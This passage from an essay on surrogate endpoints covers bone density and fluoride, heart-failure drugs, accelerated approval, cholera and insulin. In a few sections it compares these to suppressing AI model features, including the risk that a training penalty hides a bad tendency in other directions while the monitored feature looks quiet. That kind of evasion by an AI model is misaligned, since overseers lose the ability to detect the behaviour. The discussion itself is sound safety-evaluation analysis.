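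The main contrary evidence concerns a slow-release form of the drug. *Sustained-release sodium fluoride in the management of established postmenopausal osteoporosis*, written by the drug's developers, reports 70 to 80% fewer spinal fractures and no increase in hip fractures. Spinal bone mass rose by 5% in each of four treatment cycles, or about 20% in total. This gain was smaller than the 35% in the 1990 trial, but the outcome was much better. The result would be more convincing from researchers with no stake in the drug. If it is right, a gain in density on fluoride can indicate fewer fractures at one dose but not at another.

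### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a surrogate should meet. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The condition is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's marker level, knowing which treatment the patient took should not change the predicted outcome. Two women with equally dense bones should be equally likely to have a fracture, even if one of them reached that density by taking a drug.

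Fluoride almost certainly fails this test. The treated women ended up with much denser spines than the women on placebo but at least as many broken vertebrae. If denser bone protects untreated women, as observational studies suggest, then the treated women must have been more likely to break a vertebra than untreated women with the same bone density.

Even a perfect correlation between marker and outcome does not guarantee that the condition holds, as Baker and Kramer showed in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003). In the invented example, suppose breaking force is exactly 40 times density in every woman on placebo and exactly 30 times density in every woman on the drug. Density then correlates perfectly with strength within each group, but a researcher who knew only the placebo group would expect a woman on the drug with a density of 80 to have a breaking force of 3,200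 newtons. Her actual breaking force would be 2,400, less than the 2,800 of an untreated woman with a density of 70. Prentice's criterion rules out this error because it requires the same relationship in both groups.

The criterion is hard to apply. A trial can show that the treatment still affects the outcome after accounting for the marker, but a trial that finds no such effect may just be too small. Researchers often instead estimate how much of the treatment's effect the marker explains. FNIH estimates that hip density explains 62% of the effect on vertebral fractures (95% confidence interval 52 to 73%) and 65% of the effect on hip fractures (31 to 98%). A surrogate that met the criterion would explain 100%, so bone density falls short even for drugs that work, although errors in measuring density may account for some of the gap.

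### Comparing trials as well as patients

Statisticians now usually also test directly whether a drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. To do so, they treat each randomized trial as a single data point. If *x* is the drug's effect on the marker in a trial and *y* is its effect on the outcome, they fit a line through the points from many trials:

y = a + bx + error

R² is the share of the variation in *y* that the line explains. A marker with an R² near 1 is a good trial-level surrogate for the kinds of drugs in those trials.

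A marker can predict outcomes well across patients and still fail this test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer, where some patients take drugs to shrink the tumor before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable cancer left at surgery had less than half the others' risk of relapse or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, knowing that a drug cleared more tumors barely helped predict whether it prevented relapses (R² = 0.03).

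One likely reason is that less dangerous tumors are easier to clear and less likely to return. Doctors may also give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumors remain, which can reduce the difference in survival between a good first drug and a poor one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five trials of different osteoporosis drugs have these results, and that a sixth trial tests a drug that acts like fluoride:

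| Drug | Gain in bone density | Reduction in fractures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 3% | 30% |
| D | 4% | 40% |
| E | 5% | 50% |
| Fluoride-like drug | 10% | 0% |

For drugs A to E, R² is 1, and a similar drug that raised density by 3.5% should reduce fractures by 35%. With the sixth drug included, R² falls to 0.06 and the line slopes the wrong way. Density still predicts fracture reduction very well for drugs like the first five, but a researcher who had plotted only those five could not have known from the graph that it would fail for the sixth.

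A marker is therefore valid only for a particular class of interventions, as DeMets and colleagues warned. Baker and Kramer give a real example. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, but hormone therapy with estrogen and progestin lowers cholesterol and increases heart attacks.

A surrogate's validity can also decline as other treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, researchers have used the time until the disease worsens as a surrogate for survival. Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 from ten trials run when patients had few options after their first treatment failed. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46.

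### The SABRE project

The fluoride trial made regulators trust bone density less. Since the mid-1990s, companies have won approval for osteoporosis drugs with large trials that count fractures. According to IFP, these trials typically need 10,000 to 16,000 participants and cost more than $500 million.

In 2013 a group of academics started the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE), with support from FNIH and the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR), to find out whether density could replace fractures as the endpoint in such trials. They obtained data from about 15 companies on 160,000 patients in 52 randomized trials, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

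Vilaca, Schini and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD*, analyzed 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants. For each trial they compared the drug's effect on hip density with its effect on the risk of fracture. These are the results for the trials that measured density after two years:

| Type of fracture | R² (95% confidence interval) | Density gain needed to predict a benefit |
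|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 1.43% |
| All except vertebral | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 2.13% |
| Hip | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 3.07% |

The last column gives the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest advantage over placebo at which the line predicts some reduction in fractures with 95% confidence. Researchers often look for an R² of at least 0.65, which density reached for vertebral fractures but not for hip fractures. This weakness matters because about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Hip fractures are rarer, so each trial measures the drug's effect on them less precisely, which alone would lower R².

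Seventeen of the 22 trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of old bone. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the relationship also holds for other drugs. Only two of the others had two-year density data: teriparatide, which stimulates new bone, and odanacatib, which slows bone breakdown by an unusual mechanism. Both lay on the line, and R² for vertebral fractures was 0.78 without them and 0.73 with them. All five of the other drugs had one-year density data, and the results using those data still broadly fit.

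Vilaca and colleagues concluded that density predicts fractures "regardless of drug mechanism." That goes further than their evidence, because none of the 22 trials tested fluoride. The 1990 trial did not report total hip density, but density rose 10 to 12% at two sites within the hip, far above every threshold in the table. A researcher who relied on the SABRE line would have predicted a large drop in vertebral fractures. The project shows that density predicts fractures for several kinds of modern drugs, but a new drug could still behave like fluoride.

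### The FDA's decision and its limits

On December 19, 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drugs. Companies can now use it in place of fractures in phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come before approval. The decision covers the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It does not cover the 12-month measurements that SABRE also studied. *Osteoporosis Drug Development Boosted By New Bone Mineral Density Surrogate Endpoint* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the marker can support regular approval.

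The FDA's announcement does not restrict the marker to particular types of drug, so other tests have to guard against another drug like fluoride. In 2019 the agency finalized guidance on long-term laboratory and animal studies of bone quality (Mezher, 2019, *Osteoporosis*). Vilaca and colleagues expect that companies will have to use such studies to show that a new drug preserves the normal relationship between bone mass and strength, and perhaps also take bone samples from patients. IFP argues that fluoride would fail these tests today and never reach human trials. This seems likely, since the tests check for the change that made density misleading.

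FNIH had proposed a stricter rule in 2018 that also required evidence from a human trial that the drug reduced vertebral fractures. The FDA's announcement doesn't mention this condition. The agency does state in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* that whether it accepts a surrogate depends partly on how the drug works. The table lists blood pressure as suitable for drugs with any mechanism, while its older entries for bone density name specific types of drug.

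Even a surrogate that predicts fractures perfectly would not show that a drug is safe. Odanacatib raised density and reduced fractures about as much as the SABRE line predicts, but Merck abandoned it after a trial of more than 16,000 women showed an increased risk of stroke. IFP estimates that a trial based on density would need 500 to 1,000 patients, which might well be too few to detect such a risk. FNIH suggested larger and longer safety studies, possibly after approval.

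### Many interventions on one feature

For a feature in an AI model, the counterpart of a drug trial is an experiment that changes the model and compares it with an unchanged copy. Developers could remove bad examples from the training data, train on good examples, change the rewards, penalize the feature during training, or steer against it while the model runs. For each intervention, they would measure how much the feature's activity changed and how much bad behavior changed in realistic use. If the change in activity predicted the change in behavior, including for interventions not used to estimate the relationship, the feature would be a useful surrogate for those kinds of interventions.

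This is a higher standard than finding that a feature is more active in bad answers than in good ones, which is only a correlation across cases. Steering tests whether the feature affects behavior, but steering along one direction at ten strengths is more like testing ten doses of a drug than ten drugs. Testing whether suppressing a feature works across several training domains comes closer to the medical standard. Schultzberg's comparison of 183 headline experiments had the right structure, although it used an AI judge's ratings rather than a feature.

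The fluoride case suggests that developers should plot different kinds of interventions separately before combining them. Removing bad training data may make a feature less active because it weakens the underlying tendency. A training penalty might make the feature just as inactive by leading the model to represent the same tendency along other directions. Developers could check for this by training a new sparse autoencoder on the altered model and looking for the tendency in other features, which would be roughly comparable to a study of bone quality.

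Developers could do this much faster than SABRE, which spent years collecting data from different companies, because they can try each intervention on a fresh copy of the model. Measuring the outcome is harder, because serious misbehavior may be as rare in ordinary use as hip fractures are in a drug trial. Even a good marker could therefore have a low R² unless the developers observed very many conversations. They would also need to recheck the relationship for each new model, since its features may not affect behavior in the same way.

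## Heart-failure drugs that relieved symptoms and shortened lives

Patients cannot feel their bone density, and most of those in CAST had few symptoms from their extra heartbeats. Some heart-failure drugs are harder to judge because they helped people walk farther and feel better, which patients value in itself, but more of the people who took them died. Beta-blockers have nearly the opposite effect, since they prolong life but can make patients feel worse for the first few weeks.

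In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, so patients tire quickly and become short of breath. Doctors grade symptoms from New York Heart Association class I (none) to class IV (symptoms even at rest). Fleming and DeMets put the yearly death rate in severe heart failure at 20 to 40%. Researchers judged new drugs by ejection fraction, cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute) and how long patients could exercise. Higher values of all three correlate with longer survival.

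### Milrinone and the PROMISE trial

Milrinone is an inotrope, a drug that makes the heart muscle contract harder. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule inside heart cells, and the extra cyclic AMP strengthens each beat.

DiBianco, Shabetai and colleagues (1989), in *A Comparison of Oral Milrinone, Digoxin, and Their Combination*, randomly assigned 230 patients to milrinone, digoxin (a much older inotrope), both drugs or a placebo. Over 12 weeks, milrinone and digoxin each significantly increased how long patients could exercise on a treadmill.

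A longer study was more worrying. In *Survival of patients with severe congestive heart failure treated with oral milrinone*, Baim, Colucci and colleagues followed 100 patients who were still severely ill despite the usual drugs. After a month, 51% of those examined had improved by at least one class, and only 4% stopped treatment because of side effects. But 39% died within six months and 63% within a year. Many patients this ill would have died without the drug, and because the study had no control group, it could not show whether milrinone had killed any of them.

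According to Fleming and DeMets, the FDA was concerned because another group of inotropes had already proved harmful in the long run. The PROMISE trial was designed to determine whether milrinone was too. *Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1991) reports that the investigators randomly assigned 1,088 patients in class III or IV to 40 mg of milrinone a day or a placebo. Everyone also took digoxin, diuretics and an ACE inhibitor, the standard drugs of the time.

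After a median of six months, 29% of the patients on milrinone had died, compared with 23% on placebo. The risk of death was 28% higher on the drug (95% confidence interval 1 to 61%). The interval barely excludes no effect, so the evidence is weaker than in CAST. But more patients on milrinone were hospitalized (44% against 39%), more fainted, and no subgroup lived longer on the drug. Patients in class IV, who most needed relief, had a 53% higher risk of death.

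Digoxin, by contrast, had no clear effect on survival in a large trial that Fleming and DeMets cite. Both drugs had passed the treadmill test, so doctors could not have used it to tell which one was dangerous.

### Flosequinan and the PROFILE trial

Flosequinan widens blood vessels, which makes it easier for the heart to pump blood. The British company Boots launched it in 1992, according to *Chemical Aspects of Human and Environmental Overload with Fluorine*. The FDA approved it because it improved exercise tolerance in patients for whom the standard drugs had failed or caused too many problems. As a condition of approval, the agency required a trial to measure the drug's effect on deaths. One such trial, PROFILE, was already running.

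Packer, Pitt and colleagues published the full results only decades later, in *Long-Term Effects of Flosequinan on the Morbidity and Mortality of Patients* (2017). The trial included 2,354 patients with class III or IV heart failure and used a run-in period to reduce the risk of a racing heart, a known effect of the drug. Even so, 255 patients died on flosequinan and 192 on placebo over an average of ten months, with a hazard ratio of 1.39 (1.15 to 1.67). Fleming and DeMets had earlier given a relative risk of 1.43. The safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Boots withdrew the drug.

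Flosequinan did relieve symptoms, however. In the first month, patients taking it were more likely than those on placebo to report feeling better, and their heart failure was less likely to get worse. When the trial ended and everyone stopped treatment, patients who had been on flosequinan were more likely to get worse over the next month than those who had been on placebo. Packer and colleagues conclude that the drug was still relieving symptoms late in treatment. Alternatively, the disease may have advanced further in these patients while the drug hid part of the damage. Both explanations may be partly right, since Packer and colleagues also found that heart failure progressed more often on flosequinan over the whole trial.

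### Why beta-blockers help a failing heart

When the heart pumps too little blood, the body responds as it would to heavy bleeding. Nerves release noradrenaline, a relative of adrenaline, which acts on beta receptors in the heart. This raises cyclic AMP inside heart cells, which makes the heart beat faster and harder. This response can keep someone alive for a few hours or days.

According to the accepted explanation, the stimulation that keeps a failing heart going also damages it, because heart failure lasts for years and the stimulation does not let up. The muscle needs more oxygen, some of its cells die, the chambers stretch, and dangerous rhythms become more likely. The weaker heart then triggers more stimulation.

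Beta-blockers interrupt this cycle by blocking the receptors. The heart contracts less strongly at first, so doctors long considered these drugs too dangerous for patients with heart failure. Over several months, the muscle partly recovers and the ejection fraction usually rises above where it started.

Three large trials compared beta-blockers with placebo in patients who were already taking other heart-failure drugs:

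| Trial | Drug | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Reduction in risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIBIS-II (1999) | Bisoprolol | 156 of 1,327 | 228 of 1,320 | 34% (19 to 46%) |
| MERIT-HF (1999) | Metoprolol | 145 of 1,990 | 217 of 2,001 | 34% (19 to 47%) |
| COPERNICUS (2001) | Carvedilol | 130 of 1,156 | 190 of 1,133 | 35% (19 to 48%) |

The investigators stopped all three trials early because the benefit was clear. Stopping early tends to exaggerate a benefit, but three trials of different drugs are unlikely to agree this closely by chance. COPERNICUS is the closest match to PROMISE because its patients had severe heart failure, although it excluded anyone who needed intensive care or an intravenous inotrope.

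Doctors limit the early worsening by starting with a small dose. In the European Society of Cardiology's 2026 guideline, as summarized by Guideline Central (2026), the starting doses of bisoprolol and carvedilol are one eighth of the target doses.

Milrinone raises cyclic AMP by slowing its breakdown, while beta-blockers lower it by blocking the receptors that trigger its production. The 1991 PROMISE paper called the mechanism of harm "unknown," but the success of beta-blockers makes overstimulation a good explanation. The PROFILE results also fit, since flosequinan raised patients' heart rates and stress hormones. If overstimulation was the cause, milrinone did its damage through the same action that strengthened the heartbeat, whereas the harm in CAST came from off-target effects.

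Even given this explanation, noradrenaline is not a safe marker to treat. Moxonidine acts in the brain to reduce the nerve signals that reach the heart, and it lowered noradrenaline in patients' blood. But in the MOXCON trial, published in 2003, 54 patients taking moxonidine died, compared with 32 taking placebo. A drug can apparently reduce the harmful stimulation too much, too fast or in the wrong way.

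### Trading time for relief

A patient who can barely cross a room might reasonably choose easier breathing over a longer life. Fleming and DeMets accept that better exercise tolerance matters in itself and might be worth a higher risk of death.

A simple way to compare the options is to multiply the months a patient can expect to live, *L*, by the quality of those months, *q*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drug is worth taking if:

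q₁L₁ > q₀L₀

Quality of life is scored from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient can expect 12 months at a quality of 0.5, which equals 6 months in full health. By this measure, a drug that raises the quality to 0.7 is worth taking if it leaves the patient at least 8.6 months, so the patient could lose more than three months of life and still benefit overall. Real preferences are more complicated. Someone who wants to meet a grandchild due in ten months may care far more about living until then than about the average quality of the months before it.

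Fleming and DeMets reply that doctors and patients cannot make this decision without knowing how the drug affects both symptoms and deaths, and that only long trials can measure the effect on deaths. In the example, nobody can tell whether the drug leaves 11 months or 7 without such a trial.

Patients can tell whether a drug helps them breathe, but they can't tell whether it has raised their risk of dying next month, and their doctors can't easily tell either. At the rates in PROMISE, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about five to die within six months on placebo and about six on milrinone, a difference nobody would notice in an ordinary practice.

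This reply seems right for people who might live for years, but it is weaker near the end of life. A patient with two months left can lose at most two months, so they can choose sensibly without a precise estimate of the risk.

### The same drugs at the end of life

Current US guidance on inotropes follows this reasoning. Doctors still use milrinone, now as a continuous drip rather than a pill. The 2022 US recommendations, as given in Guideline Central's *Heart Failure*, depend on what the treatment is for:

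| Purpose of continuous inotropes | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Keeping a patient going until a transplant or an implanted pump | Reasonable |
| Relieving symptoms in end-stage patients who cannot have either | May be considered |
| Any other long-term use | Potentially harmful |

"End-stage" here means the patient is still very ill despite the best available drugs and devices. The American Heart Association's *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (2022) adds that palliative inotropes should fit the patient's goals.

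The evidence for palliative use is weaker than the evidence of harm. The warning against other long-term use is based on randomized trials, while the palliative recommendation is a weak one based on non-randomized studies. Doctors can therefore tell a dying patient with some confidence that the drip may shorten life, but they know less about how much better the patient will feel on it.

Under the 2026 European guideline, doctors should consider reducing or stopping beta-blockers in some patients with advanced heart failure whose organs are getting too little blood. This is meant to raise cardiac output and relieve symptoms, even though the drugs had probably helped these patients live longer.

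### Approval on condition of a further trial

The FDA's approval of flosequinan is a good example of provisional approval. Patients with few other options could get the drug immediately while a trial tracked deaths, and the manufacturer withdrew it from the market when the results came in. Some patients died because of the drug in the meantime. Without the trial, doctors might have kept prescribing it for years because their patients felt better.

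In December 1992, the FDA issued rules for accelerated approval, largely in response to the HIV epidemic. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) traces the idea to Robert Temple, who distinguished validated surrogates, which were good enough for full approval, from those that were only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug based on a "reasonably likely" surrogate, but it must then run a confirmatory trial.

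The FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) describes the current rules. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. Besides surrogates, the FDA can accept an early clinical result likely to predict an effect on death or irreversible harm. Exercise tolerance could qualify in principle. The label must explain what remains uncertain about the benefit, and the company must report on its trial about every 180 days. The FDA does not consider this route suitable if a good confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

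Congress strengthened the accelerated approval system in 2022 because many companies were late with their trials. That year, federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates, according to Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug. According to RAPS's *Accelerated approval*, this generally means the trial has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date that it is likely to meet. Flosequinan would have gone some way toward meeting this requirement, because its PROFILE trial was already in progress.

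Starting a confirmatory trial early matters partly because patients who can already get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial where they might get the placebo. Among cancer drugs that went from accelerated to full approval, the change took an average of 3 years if the trial was already running and 4.9 years if it began later, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*.

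The 2022 law also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the company neglects its trial, the trial fails to confirm a benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. Kaltenboeck and colleagues compare three withdrawals that manufacturers fought. In two of them, removing a drug for preventing premature birth took 30 months under the old procedure, and removing the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months under the new one.

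### How often confirmation has come

Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024, treating each use of a drug separately. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 189 (54%). Another 45 (13%) had been withdrawn, and 110 (32%) were awaiting a decision. Of the 234 with a decision, 81% were confirmed. The final share confirmed could be lower if drugs with disappointing results take longer to reach a decision, but most of the undecided approvals were less than five years old.

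Discovered harm accounted for a minority of withdrawals. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) reports that 8% of all accelerated approvals ended because the drug showed no benefit, 3% because nobody ran the confirmatory trial and 2% because of safety concerns. But some cases resemble flosequinan. Andexxa, which reverses the effects of blood thinners, won accelerated approval in 2018. In its confirmatory trial, 14.6% of patients on the drug developed blood clots, against 6.9% on usual care. According to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), its approval ended in December 2025.

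Withdrawals have become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. This suggests the FDA now enforces the condition more firmly, but it has not always done so. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely, but in the trials it stayed below 1%. The company has missed its deadline for confirming a benefit and still sells the drug.

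Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumor growth. A third of those that later received full approval had not been shown to improve either survival or quality of life. The confirmation rate therefore overstates how often the early marker predicted an outcome that patients would notice.

### Provisional fixes for AI models

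A developer could release a model with a suppressed feature on similar terms, perhaps as a stopgap while it works on removing the cause. Before release, the developer would start a test of how the model behaves in real use, set a date for the results and decide which results would end the suppression. It would have to check for new harms as well as the original bad behavior.

Steering is easier to withdraw than a drug because the developer can switch it off. But if the developer has trained the model further with steering on, the new training might depend on it, and withdrawal could cause problems. The developer would need to test the model without steering before relying on being able to switch it off.

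## Cholera and diabetes, where treating the effect is the right treatment

Milrinone relieved the effects of heart failure but shortened patients' lives. The standard treatments for cholera and type 1 diabetes also leave the cause in place, but they prevent many deaths. They replace what the disease takes away, which is water and salts in cholera and insulin in type 1 diabetes. In one large trial in type 2 diabetes, however, more patients died when doctors pushed their blood glucose toward normal.

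### How cholera kills

People catch cholera by swallowing food or water that contains the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*. In the small intestine, the bacterium releases a toxin that makes the cells of the lining secrete chloride. Sodium and water follow, which causes watery diarrhea. Someone with severe cholera can lose a liter of fluid an hour. Blood volume then falls too low to supply the organs, and the patient may die within hours.

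This loss of fluid does nearly all the harm. If the patient survives it, the infection ends by itself, although the diarrhea can last nine or ten days when antibiotics don't work. For most patients, a doctor can therefore keep replacing the fluid until the infection ends, without treating the bacterium.

Doctors understood by 1832 that cholera patients were losing water and salt. But *The History of Intravenous and Oral Rehydration and Maintenance Therapy of Cholera* (Nalin, 2022) reports that 40 to 60% of patients still died for more than a century afterward. Doctors who gave intravenous fluid usually gave it in bursts when a patient collapsed, and did not measure how much fluid the patient kept losing. Better intravenous treatment later solved this problem in hospitals, but it needed sterile fluid and trained staff, which most places with cholera did not have.

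### Why sugar makes salt water work

Drinking salt water makes a cholera patient's diarrhea worse because the gut does not absorb it. Adding glucose lets the gut absorb the salt water. A protein in the gut lining carries sodium and glucose into the cells together, and water follows by osmosis. The cholera toxin does not disable this protein. Daly and DuPont (2008) point out that a gut exposed to the toxin can still absorb large volumes of water while it is losing fluid.

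Robert Phillips, a US Navy researcher, saw in the early 1960s that glucose helped cholera patients absorb salt. He hoped that enough glucose would stop the diarrhea, and he sent a team to the Philippines to test a very concentrated solution. Five of about 30 patients died. An observer blamed too much fluid, since the patients were also getting large amounts by vein. Nalin suspects that the concentrated solution also drew water from the body into the gut.

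Phillips had targeted the wrong effect of cholera. Diarrhea is the most visible sign of the disease, but patients can survive a great deal of it if they get enough water and salt to replace what they lose.

A 1967 trial of fluid replacement also failed, in this case because the researchers set each patient's rate by body weight, at 500 or 750 milliliters an hour, rather than by how much fluid the patient was losing. A patient who lost 1,000 milliliters an hour and received 750 was 3 liters short after 12 hours and slipped back toward shock. A patient who lost only 250 milliliters an hour received far too much and began to swell.

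Nalin and colleagues solved this in 1968 by measuring how much fluid each patient lost over four to six hours, then having the patient drink the same volume over the next period. Patients already in shock still needed intravenous fluid at the start, but the oral solution cut the total amount they needed by 80%. Nalin is writing partly about his own achievement, but the two failed trials support his account of why matching intake to losses mattered.

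### The refugee camp at Bongaon

In 1971 the war in what is now Bangladesh drove an estimated 10 million refugees into India, and cholera broke out in the camps. Dilip Mahalanabis, a doctor from a research center in Calcutta, went to the border town of Bongaon. In *Miracle cure for an old scourge* (2009), an interview in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, he recalled finding two hospital rooms full of severely ill patients lying on the floor. Only two of his team could give intravenous fluid, and within 48 hours he realized the fluid would run out.

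The team kept the intravenous fluid for the worst cases and gave everyone else an oral solution, which relatives collected in cups from large drums. The relatives had no way to measure how much fluid a patient had lost, so patients drank according to their thirst. Dhiman Barua of the World Health Organization (WHO), who visited the camp, explained that the solution tastes wonderful to someone who is badly dehydrated and unpleasant to someone who has recovered.

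In *Oral fluid therapy of cholera among Bangladesh refugees* (1973), Mahalanabis, Choudhuri and colleagues reported that 3.6% of 3,703 patients died. In a demonstration unit that treated 1,190 of them, 1% died, which implies a death rate of almost 5% among the rest. In *A revolution in the management of diarrhoea*, Fontaine and Newton put the death rate at 20 to 30% in camps that used only intravenous fluid.

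Refugees were not randomly assigned to camps, so the comparison cannot show how large the benefit was. Bongaon may have treated milder cases, or its patients may have arrived sooner. Nalin calls the 30% figure for the other camps an estimate. Laboratory tests confirmed cholera in only 79 of 100 Bongaon patients. Several medical journals rejected the paper because they did not believe the results.

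Still, a death rate of 30% at Bongaon would have meant about 1,100 deaths instead of about 133. Differences between patients could explain part of that gap but probably not most of it, because hospital studies had already shown that the solution replaced lost fluid. Evidence from a recent outbreak also shows how much fluid matters. *Determinants of cholera fatalities in Malawi* compared patients who died in the 2022–23 outbreak with survivors and found that inadequate intravenous fluid in the first six hours was associated with more than 45 times the odds of death. Some of those patients may have been harder to treat to begin with, but such a strong association is difficult to explain that way.

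Oral rehydration was then used to treat other kinds of diarrhea. Yearly deaths from diarrhea among children under five fell from about five million to under 500,000 by 2018, according to Nalin. Barua thought oral rehydration solution played a large part in the earlier decline but was not the only cause.

### What antibiotics add

Antibiotics, which act on the cause, do help. *Guidelines for the management of paediatric cholera infection* describes a 2014 review of 39 trials that found antibiotics shortened the diarrhea by about a day and a half and halved its total volume. Patients also shed bacteria for almost three fewer days, which should protect the people around them.

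But killing the bacteria is no substitute for fluid. Nalin notes that many early antibiotic trials seemed to fail because they counted deaths among patients who were not getting enough fluid. Once patients got enough fluid, researchers could see that tetracycline shortened the illness. It also made oral treatment easier because fluid losses shrank from one period to the next, so a patient who drank as much as he had lost in the last period took in slightly more than he was losing.

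WHO's *Cholera* (2026) says that most people with cholera have mild symptoms or none and need only the oral solution. Severe cases also need intravenous fluid and antibiotics. Some national guidelines recommend antibiotics for moderate cases too.

Cholera still kills many people, though mostly where treatment is late or missing. The Global Task Force on Cholera Control's *WHO Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) gives 560,823 reported cases and 6,028 deaths for 2024, a death rate of 1.1%. WHO cites estimates of 21,000 to 143,000 deaths a year, including unreported cases. Rehydration saves the patient but doesn't clean the contaminated water, so other people can still catch the disease.

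### Replacing insulin in type 1 diabetes

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Insulin lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood and limits the breakdown of fat. Without it, glucose builds up in the blood and draws water out through the kidneys. The liver also turns fat into acids called ketones, which can make the blood dangerously acidic. Before insulin treatment began in 1922, most people with the disease died within a few years of diagnosis.

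Injected insulin replaces what the lost cells made. It does not stop the immune attack or bring the cells back. For someone who has already lost most of them, stopping the attack would come too late, so replacing insulin is the main treatment left.

A separate question was how closely insulin treatment should imitate a healthy pancreas. A moderate dose of insulin prevents the thirst and weight loss of untreated diabetes but can leave blood glucose well above normal. Over many years, people with diabetes often develop damage to the nerves and to the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. Doctors disagreed about whether high glucose caused this damage or only accompanied it.

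The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT) settled the matter. *Mediation of the association of smoking and microvascular complications by glycemic control* reports that the investigators enrolled 1,441 people aged 13 to 39 between 1983 and 1989. They randomly assigned 711 to intensive treatment, which aimed for glucose as close to normal as was safe, and 730 to conventional treatment, which aimed to keep patients well and free of symptoms. About half had no eye damage at the start, and the rest had mild to moderate damage.

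The trial's main marker was glycated hemoglobin (HbA1c), the share of hemoglobin with glucose attached. It reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months and is usually below 5.7% in people without diabetes. According to *Vascular memory*, HbA1c averaged 7.4% with intensive treatment and 9.0% with conventional treatment over a mean of 6.5 years.

*Molecular mechanism and intervention measures of microvascular complications in diabetes* summarizes the results:

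| Damage | Lower risk with intensive treatment |
|---|---|
| New eye damage, in people with none at the start | 76% |
| Progression to severe eye damage, in people with mild damage at the start | 47% |
| Large amounts of protein in the urine, in people with eye damage at the start | 56% |
| Nerve damage that doctors could confirm by examination | 64% |

Protein in the urine is only a marker of kidney damage, but the eye and nerve results are closer to what patients care about. Because the treatment was randomized and the difference in glucose between the groups was large, the trial is strong evidence that lowering glucose prevents the damage. It also showed that a lack of symptoms was a poor guide to whether treatment was good enough.

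The benefit lasted after the trial ended. The two groups' glucose levels converged, and by the eleventh year of follow-up their HbA1c differed by only 0.1 points, but the people who had received intensive treatment still had less damage. Years of high glucose apparently do harm that later improvement cannot fully undo.

The main harm was severe hypoglycemia, in which glucose falls so low that a person may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness. *Insulin-Like Growth Factor Replacement Therapy for Diabetic Neuropathy* reports that intensive treatment tripled the risk, and that 43% of severe episodes happened during sleep, when people are less likely to notice the warning signs. Most doctors judged that the benefit outweighed this risk for young people with decades of possible complications ahead of them.

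### The price of leaving the cause in place

A cholera patient needs replacement fluid for a few days. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin for life, and the right dose changes with meals, exercise and illness. A common way to calculate a dose before a meal is:

dose = C / r + (G − T) / s

Here *C* is the carbohydrate in the meal and *r* is how many grams one unit of insulin covers. *G* is the current glucose level, *T* is the target and *s* is how far one unit lowers glucose. Suppose that a woman is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, one unit covers 10 grams, and her glucose is 200 milligrams per deciliter with a target of 120. If one unit lowers it by 40, she needs:

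60 / 10 + (200 − 120) / 40 = 8 units

The 8 units may be too much if she then goes for a long run, because exercise also lowers glucose, or too little if she has an infection. A healthy pancreas continuously adjusts its insulin output and cuts it when glucose falls, but injected insulin keeps acting. Pumps that adjust the dose using a glucose sensor can now make some of these corrections, but they can fail.

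Someone who makes almost no insulin can develop dangerous levels of ketones within a day of stopping insulin treatment and can die within days. Years of successful treatment give no protection, because the treatment never restored the missing insulin-producing cells. Patients therefore depend on an unbroken supply, which a war or a high price can interrupt.

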